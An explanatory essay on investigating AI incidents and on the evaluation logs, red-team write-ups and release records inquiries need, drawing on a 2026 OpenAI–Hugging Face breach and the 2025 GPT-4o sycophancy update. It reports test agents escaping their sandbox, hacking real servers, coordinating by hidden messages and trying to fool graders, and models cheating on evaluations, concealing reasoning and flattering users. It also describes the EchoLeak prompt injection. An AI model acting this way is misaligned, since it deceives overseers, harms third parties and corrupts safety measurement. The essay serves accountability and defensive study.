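# Evaluation records and independent investigation after AI incidents

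## What an inquiry has to find out, and why records made at the time matter

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts seriously outside what its developer or user intended. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The developer, outside researchers, a regulator or a court may hold an inquiry after either one. The inquiry has to reconstruct what the software did, and also examine how the organisation built the system, tested it and let it run. To examine the organisation, it depends on contemporaneous records, meaning records that people made when they ran a test or took a decision, before anyone knew the outcome.

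Definitions of an AI "incident" differ on whether near misses count. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that the EU's AI Act and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, use the term only for events that have caused harm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes events that nearly caused harm. This difference matters in practice because people tend to monitor and investigate what their definition covers.

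### How developers test and release models

Before a developer releases a model, it runs evaluations, which are set tests in which staff give the model tasks and score the results to learn what it can do or how it tends to behave. One of these, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs it with some of the usual safeguards off. OpenAI explained in an August 2026 technical report that it does this to measure the model's underlying ability and then design protections to match. In red-teaming, which is less scripted, testers try to make a system fail or misbehave before others do.

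Both methods mostly catch failures that somebody thought to look for. Sidhu and colleagues point out that real use can reveal others, for instance through attacks or unplanned uses. So an inquiry may well find that no test covered the exact failure, and it will then have to examine the results of similar tests.

A test run can produce an evaluation log, which holds the model version, settings, inputs, outputs and scores. If the model works through a task in many steps, there may also be a transcript of the run, which records each action the model took and, if the developer keeps it, the reasoning the model wrote out. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which risks they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold.

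A release decision record states who approved a model's release, on what evidence and over what objections. The public normally sees only the system card, in which the developer describes the model's tests and risks at release.

"Release" here includes a developer's internal use of a model as well as its commercial launch. A model starts acting on real computers well before any customer uses it, because the developer trains it with tools, gives it to staff as an assistant and runs it in test systems connected to other machines. Each of these steps is a decision to let the model act with certain permissions, and an inquiry can ask the same questions about each one as about a public launch. Some of the most serious known incidents happened at this stage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all said that their models hacked real systems during internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning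 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A system card comes with a public release, so a model that stays inside the company may never have one.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) left the environment in which OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal-only research model drove most of the activity. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and they downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had traced the agents to OpenAI. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July, and the company announced the link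 on 21 July. On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate investigation.

### Four questions

An inquiry into an event of this kind has to answer four questions:

1. What happened?
2. What did the developer know, and when?
3. What options did it have?
4. What did it choose, and why?

Even establishing what happened is often difficult. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models so fixed on passing the test that they broke into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions. The outside investigators read the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.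 The first account would lead a developer to guard its answer keys, while the second would require it to worry about models that set out to deceive whoever grades them.

It is harder still to establish what the developer knew, because different people in a company know different things. According to OpenAI, an internal team had noticed around 26 May that an agent was leaving messages for other agents, and that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym run. Another alert on 5 July led to a security response, but the leaders in charge of it did not understand that the agents were communicating, or what that meant. They seem to have been unaware of what the team had noticed in May and what the on-call staff had found in June. There were also other warnings about the model. Fortune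 (2026) reported that, in the week OpenAI disclosed the breach, it also published a post about the same model escaping its test environments on other occasions. Investigators would want to know when staff learned of each of those escapes, and whom they told.

Evidence of what a developer knew may be in a bug report, a chat message or a customer's complaint, as well as in automated alerts. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the cases.

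The options that matter are those people had at the time, with the tools and information then available. One was to stop the test run on 27 June. Another was to monitor the models' written reasoning during the evaluations. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied OpenAI's technical report, says the company already had software for this and used it on many training runs, but not on these evaluations. To judge how much it would have helped, an inquiry would need to know what the software could detect in early July, before OpenAI improved it in response to the incident.

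OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that the run did not need to stop, and OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, after two days of repairs. The technical report's passage on 27 June gives the staff's advice in a single sentence, without the reasons. The staff may have had good reasons, for example that the activity looked contained or that similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. But without knowing the reasons, a reader cannot tell whether the staff judged the situation carefully, and the lesson for other developers depends on that.

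These questions require different records. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish technical context, such as logs of what agents did and of changes to their permissions, from organisational context, which includes design decisions, documented safeguards, and the channels staff use to give approval or escalate concerns. Investigators can establish much of what happened from logs and transcripts, but can learn almost nothing from them about why someone decided to carry on.

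### Why later accounts are not enough

An accurate system card could still omit information that an inquiry needs. The developer writes it for the public at launch and chooses what to include. It has no obvious place for tests that staff dropped, objections from colleagues or safer plans that management rejected. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry and listed testing before release among the subjects on which outsiders lacked information.

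The problem with a company's account after the event is that it comes from people who know the outcome and have customers, regulators and courts to think about. OpenAI published more about the Hugging Face incident than it had to, so outsiders can see how its account changed. On 21 July OpenAI called the main model "pre-release". A week later it added that the model was a research prototype and "was never intended for public release". That may be true, but an outsider can't check it without a document from before July that states what the model was for.

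OpenAI's wording on responsibility also varied, even within one day. In its technical report of 26 August, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post of the same date it wrote "should have". With the first phrase OpenAI concedes that an earlier response was possible, and with the second it comes close to conceding that not responding earlier was a failure. Neither document explains the difference, which could be an accident of drafting but might matter a great deal to a court.

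The published record also has gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the prompt, the instructions that its researchers gave the agents. Some facts first came out in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, although Fortune (2026) observed that companies typically put such facts in a written report. The most important limit, which OpenAI stated openly, is that the technical report concentrates on technical lessons. The company is continuing a separate review of how its staff respond to warnings of this sort, and what people chose, and why, falls largely under that review.

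None of this requires bad faith, since early accounts are often wrong because the people writing them don't yet know better. OpenAI was still finding things out, and METR remarked that the company's understanding kept changing while the outside investigators were at work. But an inquiry that has only the published versions can't tell whether a change was an honest correction or was made because it was convenient.

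Staff memory can also be distorted. Whoever handled the alert of 27 June has since learned what those agents went on to do. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it has happened, can lead a witness to recall more worry than they felt. A pending lawsuit gives the same witness a reason to recall less. A note written that afternoon, recording what the alert looked like and why the run could continue, would be free of both distortions. Interviews are still necessary because people leave much of what they think unwritten, but they work far better when the investigator can show the witness a dated document.

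Records made at the time have their own slant, because people at work write for their managers and, increasingly, with lawyers in mind. An article in the National Law Review warns AI companies that decisions from their early stages can later become the central evidence in an investigation, and recommends that they carry out a "privileged" risk assessment, which legal confidentiality would help to shield from outsiders. Such records can therefore be guarded, thin or self-serving. But they were written before the outcome was known, so unless someone altered them later, they were not adjusted to fit it.

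### Inquiries into causes, breaches and liability

An inquiry's findings also depend on who conducts it. A no-blame inquiry looks for causes to prevent a recurrence, and does not decide fault or liability. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) conducts such inquiries in American transport. For AI, the nearest equivalents so far have been voluntary, like the METR and Redwood investigation, for which OpenAI set the range of dates. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, Zaheed Kara judged that such investigations had produced concrete lessons but that their limited scope "left important questions unanswered".

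A regulator brings an enforcement case to establish whether a company broke a rule. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In October it sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. The office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. By early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could end in fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg story. Much of the argument is about jurisdiction, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened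 during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk. A case like that could be decided on the legal question without anyone establishing why the June alert did not stop the run. American states also have their own powers. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, Axios reported, and other attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents.

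In a lawsuit, a court decides whether one party owes another a remedy, usually damages but sometimes an order to stop doing something. A public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September 2026. The suit claims that OpenAI is liable for the attack because it failed to rein in hundreds of agents it knew were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the nonprofit also wants the court to prevent further hacking and that OpenAI calls the case without merit. The case depends largely on what OpenAI knew, and each side has good reason to put forward the documents that help it and explain away the rest.

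All of these inquiries call for much the same records. A frank note by the engineer on call would help a safety investigator understand how staff tell real alarms from false ones. But the same note could become the plaintiff's best exhibit in the California case, which gives engineers who know this a reason to write less down.

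## Recording tests and red-team findings before release

Software can record much of what an inquiry needs while a test runs, without relying on people to be candid. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes a free tool called Inspect that runs evaluations and automatically logs each one. Its log format is a good example because it is public and detailed. However, it leaves out some information that only a person can supply, and a developer's records are likely to be least complete on those points.

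### What an evaluation log has to hold

An outsider first has to know which model ran. The log format described in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* has fields for the model's name and the arguments that the tester passed to it. The name may not be enough, because developers sometimes update a model without renaming it, and an unreleased model can change from week to week. The tester should therefore add the identifier of the exact checkpoint, the saved copy of the model under test. The log also records any "fallback", where a second model answered in place of the first, as well as which version of the test's code ran and whether the tester was using changes not yet in the project's history.

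The system prompt is the standing set of instructions a model receives before anything from the user. Inspect keeps it in the message history of each attempt, but it can still be hard to work out everything the model saw. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that instructions may come from the test, the model's provider, and the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its prompts and tools. For the Hugging Face incident, outsiders did not even have the researchers' prompt.

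The tools a model had, especially internet access, can change what a score means. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another government testing body, had been running a popular coding test with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its staff discovered the difference by reading transcripts the other evaluators had posted, since the test's documentation didn't clearly state which setting was preferred.

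The record should have a separate entry for which safeguards were on during the test. Inspect records any policy for approving the model's use of tools, and any monitors used in the run. But a developer may also run filters on its own servers, and someone has to note by hand whether those were on. Testers often switch them off on purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, about a July 2026 case in which agents under test acted against real people and organisations, explains that the institute gives models open internet access and disables some safety filters to find out what they can do. A reader who did not know that filters were off might think an ordinary customer could get the same results, or blame a filter that was not running.

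A model chooses its words partly at random. The main sampling setting, temperature, controls how random the choice is. There may also be a seed, the number that starts the random sequence. Inspect records the settings at the start of a run and any later change, including who made it and when. Logging what the model did is also useful, because it may not match the settings. When UK AISI reviewed some of its own hacking tests, it found that two models had hardly used their reasoning mode, although the testers had set it to "high".

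Inspect records how many attempts the tester planned and how many finished without error. If a run fails and the tester uses the retry command, Inspect writes a new log and keeps the old one. The two logs share a task identifier, according to *Log Files*, UK AISI's guide to the format.

The transcript should include everything the tools returned, including error messages. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with AgentHarm, a test of how readily agents do harmful things. Its error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark" in it, which revealed to the models that they were in a test. Researchers noticed this only later, and they could not have noticed it from transcripts without tool output. To save space, Inspect keeps the raw exchange with the model's server only for the first few calls and for errors,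 so a developer has to turn on an option to keep all of it.

The grader may be a simple program that compares answers, another AI model acting as a judge, or a person. Kirgis and colleagues recommend storing the grader's input, the rubric and the decision. If someone corrects a score, Inspect keeps the original next to the new value, with the editor's name and reason. However, anyone able to overwrite the file could also remove that history.

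Testers can have good reasons to exclude an attempt, such as a server crash. UK AISI's *inspect log* lists one command that drops attempts from a finished log's results and another that scores them as empty attempts. If a model refuses in 30 of 100 attempts and succeeds in 35, its success rate is 50% if the tester drops the refusals and 35% if the tester counts them as failures. Either figure is defensible, but readers need to know which one the tester reported.

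An inquiry into what a developer knew also has to establish who read the results and when. Inspect records this only partly. A tester can tag a log "needs_qa", a reviewer can change the tag to "qa_passed", and the log will keep the reviewer's name, the time and the reason. But people have to remember to do this, and opening a log leaves no entry in it. A dated list of who received each result would largely settle, for example, whether OpenAI's leaders had heard of the May and June warnings by 5 July.

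### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer runs a model 300 times and sees no failures. If the true chance of failure on each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. With p at 1%, this comes to about 5%. In other words, a model that fails one time in a hundred would still get through 300 runs without a failure about one time in twenty. Statisticians express this by saying that the test puts a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. (A handy approximation for the bound is 3 divided by the number of clean runs.)

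If people use the model 100,000 times a day, a 1% failure rate would mean about 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out 1%. To rule out more than one failure a day, the developer would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. This assumes that the test resembles real use. The variety of runs also matters, because ten attempts at each of 30 tasks reveal less about untested tasks than one attempt at each of 300. So "no failures found" in a release memo means little without the number and kind of runs.

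Unrecorded reruns are a worse problem. Suppose a developer requires a model to complete 100 runs without a failure before release. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of passing (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the developer allows up to five attempts at the whole test, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 90% (1 − (1 − 0.37)⁵).

A model that is ten times safer, failing 0.1% of the time, has about a 90% chance of passing on its first attempt. An inquiry that receives only the passing log cannot tell whether it came from this model's first attempt or the much worse model's fifth. With all the logs it usually could, because five full attempts by the worse model would contain about five failures in 500 runs.

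This can happen without anyone cheating. A team might rerun a test because the network failed, or to see whether a change to the model worked. In the second case, the earlier failures belong to a different version, and the team can fairly set them aside as long as the records show what changed. Inspect's shared task identifier links a broken run to its retry, but a tester who starts the test over should note which attempt it is and why the team is repeating it.

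### What researchers found in transcripts

Several groups have gone back through transcripts and found that the headline score was wrong, or that it concealed something important.

Some safety test scores are too low, which leads the developer to underrate a danger. UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts, in which nine models each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks. The usual summary of such a test is the share of tasks a model solved at least once, called Pass@10 when there are ten attempts. About 30% of one model's transcripts were unusually long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model had refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. The institute concluded that it could not say whether the model could do tasks it had not tried.

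Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which a model works as a customer-service agent for an imaginary airline, using results from 13 models. They found that 25 of its 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, in eight the instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading contained errors. The score counts the tasks that a model gets right five times out of five. When they removed the flawed tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

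The same researchers found that models with similar scores could behave very differently. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to break the rules when a customer pushed it to, for instance by granting a refund that the policy did not allow. An airline choosing between them on the score alone would not have seen this difference.

Other scores are too high because the model passed without doing the task as intended. CAISI looked for such cases in logs it had already collected for other purposes. On a set of 40 hacking puzzles, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up the answer online three times and the older o3 once. On a coding test of 498 tasks, o4-mini passed five by removing checks or adding special cases to satisfy the grader instead of fixing the problem. On a third test, GPT-4o was supposed to take a server down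 by exploiting a particular flaw. Instead it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grading program counted this as a success.

These numbers are small, and CAISI judged that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its tests. Failed attempts were much more common. A pass-or-fail score does not record these attempts, though they are exactly what people investigating a later incident would want to see. CAISI could count them only because it had kept transcripts from when it was not looking for cheating.

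More recent models behave in the same way. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. UK AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because an AI monitor did the counting and may have missed cases. In one run, the testers had made the task impossible to solve by setting it up wrongly. The model ran code on an outside server to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. A table of results would not distinguish that run from any other failure.

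A transcript does not explain everything a model did. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote out no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and that models did not reliably admit to cheating when the institute asked them. Investigators should therefore give more weight to the recorded actions and tool output than to what the model wrote about them.

Someone also has to find the relevant passages among thousands of transcripts, and software for this can miss some. Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but models often refused in other terms. An AI reviewer given detailed definitions did much better, reaching 99% accuracy against labels assigned by hand. They advise checking a sample of the transcripts that such a tool did not flag, to find what it missed.

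### Recording red-team findings

Red-teamers improvise, so their findings don't fit neatly into a log format like Inspect's, and someone has to write each one up. An ordinary bug tracker can hold most of the information a write-up needs. CAISI's server-flooding case can serve as an example, although it came from a search of old logs rather than from red-teaming.

The finding should include the model version, the exact steps, and a link to the transcript. A severity rating should include the name of the person who gave it and the harm they had in mind. In CAISI's test the harm was a misleading score, but the same action against a live server would be an attack that knocks it offline. If a manager later lowers the rating, the original should stay visible.

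The record should give a count of how often the problem recurs, such as 3 in 20 attempts, because "intermittent" is too vague. Trying other models and tasks also helps. CAISI found that several models had got round the same few tasks, which suggested that those tasks had loopholes.

The next thing to record is who was told, on what date and in how much detail. "Agents are leaving each other messages" is a different warning from a transcript that shows what the messages were for. Investigators in the OpenAI case would want to know which of these the internal team passed on in May, and to whom.

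The record of the fix should describe what changed. CAISI added a rule to the task instructions that a model must use the named flaw or its attempt would count as a failure. It also began adopting a new version of the test with some of the loopholes closed. For coding tests, where models had looked up answers online, it decided to cut off internet access. Unlike cutting off access, a new rule works only if the model follows it. The models UK AISI tested sometimes broke explicit rules, so a fix that consists only of new instructions needs a particularly thorough retest.

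The retest should repeat the original steps on the changed system enough times to tell whether the failure rate has dropped. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs and the fix does nothing, the team still has about an 82% chance of seeing 20 clean runs in a row.

Developers may leave a finding unfixed because they could not reproduce the problem, decided that another safeguard covers it, accepted the risk or ran out of time. Any of these reasons can be acceptable, but the tracker should record which one applied, who made the decision and what would cause them to reopen the case. If the entry says only "closed", an inquiry cannot tell whether anyone considered the risk. OpenAI's on-call staff in effect closed a finding without a fix when they advised on 27 June that the run did not need to stop.

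### What investigators need after an incident

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from what an investigator would need after an agent has caused harm, and works back to what developers and the companies that deploy agents should keep. It separates what should go into every incident report from more sensitive material, which the company should retain and hand over on request.

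| | In the incident report | Retained for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that matter and are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, including written reasoning, with times, locations, anonymised user and session identifiers, and component identifiers |
| System documentation | Links to public documents such as the system card; exact model and system version; settings such as temperature and random seed | Architecture, training methods and data, evaluation methods and results, and safety measures; a log of changes for each new version |
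| Tools | Each tool's name and version, what it let the agent do and reach, how to use it, what access it required, and what user data it collects | What the agent did or tried to do with the tool, and what came back; the instructions the agent had; how it got access; user data available to the tool; the tool's state before, during and after; any errors |

They also want developers to set up secure access to the model itself for investigators, including access to its internals in serious cases, because investigators can understand some incidents only by recreating them. Recreating an incident requires the same model version and surrounding software.

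Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers showed that an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak confidential data without the user doing anything. The public notices describe what happened but not how or why Copilot complied. Ezell and colleagues write that to find this out, investigators would need logs of Copilot's inputs and outputs, its reasoning, and the documentation and change logs for its defences. Investigators could also use these records to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

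The list covers the system and its surroundings well, which suits the paper's aim of tracing an incident to its causes. It covers less of what people in the company knew. It includes evaluation results as one item among many, but has no separate entry for who read them or for red-team findings that the developer chose not to fix. A developer that followed the list exactly could answer most questions about what its agent did, but would still need the records described above to show what its staff had been told.

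### Objections to keeping everything

The most obvious objection to keeping full logs is the cost of storing them, since a single Inspect log can run to several gigabytes. Logs get this large partly because an agent's software sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. A log that stores each call in full therefore holds the first message hundreds of times, and its size grows with the square of the number of steps. Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses the rest. UK AISI says that this shrinks the logs of typical agent tests by a factor of ten, and those of longer tasks by much more.

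Reading transcripts costs more than storing them. CAISI says manual review may be "prohibitively time-consuming", and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that having a leading model read very long transcripts repeatedly can be very expensive. But they argue that a close reading of a few transcripts is often worth more than spending the same money on extra runs. A developer can also store everything now and read most of it only if something goes wrong.

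Sampling is a good way to reduce how many transcripts people have to read, but a poor way to decide which ones to store, because it can miss rare failures. For reading, Dubois and colleagues suggest picking transcripts from across the range of scores and lengths, and taking extra from rare but important categories. Among 498 coding tasks, CAISI found five that o4-mini had passed without a real fix. If CAISI had kept a random tenth of the 498 transcripts, there would have been about a 59% chance of keeping none of the five.

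Privacy is a stronger objection, but it applies mainly to customers' conversations. Test inputs are usually invented, though an agent with internet access can pick up real people's data, and the OpenAI agents downloaded private code from Hugging Face. Ezell and colleagues propose tiered retention, in which a company keeps complete logs for a set period and extends it if an investigation needs them. Companies would keep logs for longer where agents handle money, for instance, or look at material about weapons. Some companies already did something similar in 2025. Anthropic, for example, kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, so an investigation of an incident involving them may lack evidence.

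A short default retention period would suit pre-release tests badly. At OpenAI, 54 days passed between the first signs, around 26 May, and the 19 July alert that led staff to discover the break-in. A 30-day limit on test logs would have deleted the evidence from May before anyone knew it mattered. There are far fewer tests than customer conversations, so it seems reasonable to keep all test logs and apply the tiers only to customer data.

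Developers also worry about trade secrets, because transcripts can reveal how they build and prompt their models. Test makers worry that published answers will end up in the training data of future models and spoil the test. Red-team records may also contain working attacks. These are good reasons not to publish records, but they don't justify deleting them. CAISI suggests that evaluators release transcripts for a representative subset of tasks or, where even that is impossible, the configuration and the method of review. Kirgis and colleagues recommend redaction, together with controlled access for independent evaluators. A developer could go further and put a complete copy in sealed storage, to be opened only for an agreed reason such as an incident.

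Sealed storage does less to ease fears about liability. Ezell and colleagues observe that companies are unsure what legal risk they take on by documenting incidents, and that this discourages them from doing it thoroughly. A court may be able to order a company to open a sealed record, so companies still have a reason to write less down.

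## Recording the decision to release

An investigator needs the release decision record to find out why somebody decided that the test results were good enough, because even a complete set of test logs would not show this. A page or two is usually enough if it links to the evidence. Most of the effort goes into writing down what everyone involved already knows and would otherwise leave unsaid.

### What the record should contain

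The record should begin with the decision, its date, the exact model version, and who will get the model, with which tools and for what purpose. The purpose is easy to leave out because it seems obvious at the time. Outsiders had no dated statement of purpose for the model behind the Hugging Face incident.

The record should name the person with authority to approve the release and, separately, the people that person consulted. A team's name isn't enough, because teams change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whether or not the team was disbanded, an investigator should be able to find the people who assessed a particular model in June.

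The record should also include the evidence the decision-maker saw, which may be much less than the company had. If that was only a slide, the author should attach it and link to the logs and red-team findings behind it. Then, if the slide reads "no significant failures" while the bug tracker holds an open finding, the investigator can see where the warning was left out.

The author should also give the thresholds that the model had to meet and the version of the rules they came from. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety framework between February and July 2026, so a note that a release was "within policy" could mean several things. The date of each threshold matters too, because a developer can set a threshold to fit results it has already seen. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches "Critical" capability until it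 has specified safeguards that meet the standard for that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that its Astra model had become the first to reach that level, in cybersecurity. Investigators looking into Astra would want to know what safeguards OpenAI counted as sufficient and when it settled on that standard.

Known gaps are things that nobody tested or that the tests could not show. Anthropic (2026) gives an example on the page that tracks its framework's history. When the company reviewed its compliance in 2024, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Its internal report on the model's capabilities had already disclosed this, so a later reader could tell that staff knew the scores might be too low.

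The record should include any dissent in the objector's own words, followed by the decision-maker's answer. It should also list the alternatives people considered, such as a delay, a release to fewer users or an extra safeguard, with the decision-maker's reasons for rejecting each one. After an incident, people can easily forget options they discussed before the release or think of new ones that nobody had raised.

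Finally, the record should state any conditions on the release and what would trigger its withdrawal. A useful trigger includes a measurable sign of trouble and the name of someone who can act on it, because a general promise to "monitor closely" doesn't commit anyone to act.

The author has to finish the record before the release, because hindsight bias can set in within hours, once staff see how the model behaves in real use. Later changes should go below the original as dated additions, including corrections of plain errors. If the record gives a wrong test score, the decision-maker may have relied on it, and overwriting the score would hide that.

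Smaller decisions need only a few lines. Two sentences of reasons would have been enough for the on-call staff's advice of 27 June 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues for much more documentation during training. It says structured safety documentation should be a requirement before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. OpenAI's long-term aim is for this documentation to amount to a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence about the risks.

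### What the developers' frameworks require

OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 framework in September 2026, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported in August that a new version was coming. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and EU rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since 8 July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has been at version 3.1 since 17 April.

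All three companies leave the decision to insiders. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The same leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust have to approve the decision only if it depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

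Google (2026) says that a Launch Review forum approves model releases at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an "appropriate corporate governance body" would review a safety case before the general release of a model with dangerous capabilities. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company later extended these reviews to large internal rollouts. An inquiry would still need to find out who sat on these bodies and what each of them thought.

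OpenAI's staff write two main documents for the advisory group. The Capabilities Report gives the test results. The Safeguards Report covers how severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards work, the remaining risk and the limits of the information. OpenAI promises to document these reports and the group's "decision and reasoning". It does not promise to record the chief executive's reasons for rejecting the group's advice, though it says it will publish its reasoning for major deployments.

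The newer OpenAI document goes further by requiring staff to write down why the remaining risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". If such a condition arises, OpenAI commits to reassessing the risk and updating its report on the model. This is close to a trigger for withdrawing the model, but OpenAI does not mention withdrawal.

Anthropic's main document is the Risk Report, which sets out the evidence and safeguards for its models and explains why the benefits justify the risks. The company asks staff for critical feedback on each draft and sends it to the decision-makers with the report, then to the board and the trust. This is closer to a record of dissent than anything in OpenAI's framework. But Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than for every release. Between reports, it publishes a separate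 analysis of a new public model only if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. Some decisions about internal use are reviewed only in the next report. Anthropic says it will discuss there whether they still look reasonable given what it has learned since, which is a useful check, though the reviewers will already know how the decisions turned out.

Written reasoning has become more important at Anthropic because the company's safety policy is now less fixed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability, and that the company committed to pausing if it could not put them in place. Since February 2026 the policy has relied more on Anthropic's own analysis of whether the risks are justified. An outsider could check compliance with a fixed rule by comparing test results with the list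 of safeguards, but needs to see Anthropic's reasons to check its judgement about the risks.

Outsiders see only part of this material. For major deployments, OpenAI publishes the scope and results of its tests and its reasoning, but may redact or summarise them. Anthropic publishes a redacted Risk Report, discloses where each redaction is, and shares the full version with at least 200 employees. It must obtain a public outside review only if the report covers a model that could largely automate AI research and the redactions are substantial. The trust can also request a review, which may be private. The reviewers receive the report after the chief executive has approved it, so they cannot influence the original decision. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the framework's new governance section "thin" and found that the company still relied on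 internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

These frameworks also focus on catastrophes. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. A developer could follow such rules and still have no record of why it released an update that caused less severe problems.

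### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

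Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, found the first statement "relatively thin". He was much happier with OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer review that followed on 2 May, and likened it to a good postmortem of a service outage. The review is unusually frank and is the main source for what happened inside the company.

OpenAI had combined several changes in the update, including fresher data, a new way of using the model's memory of past chats, and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

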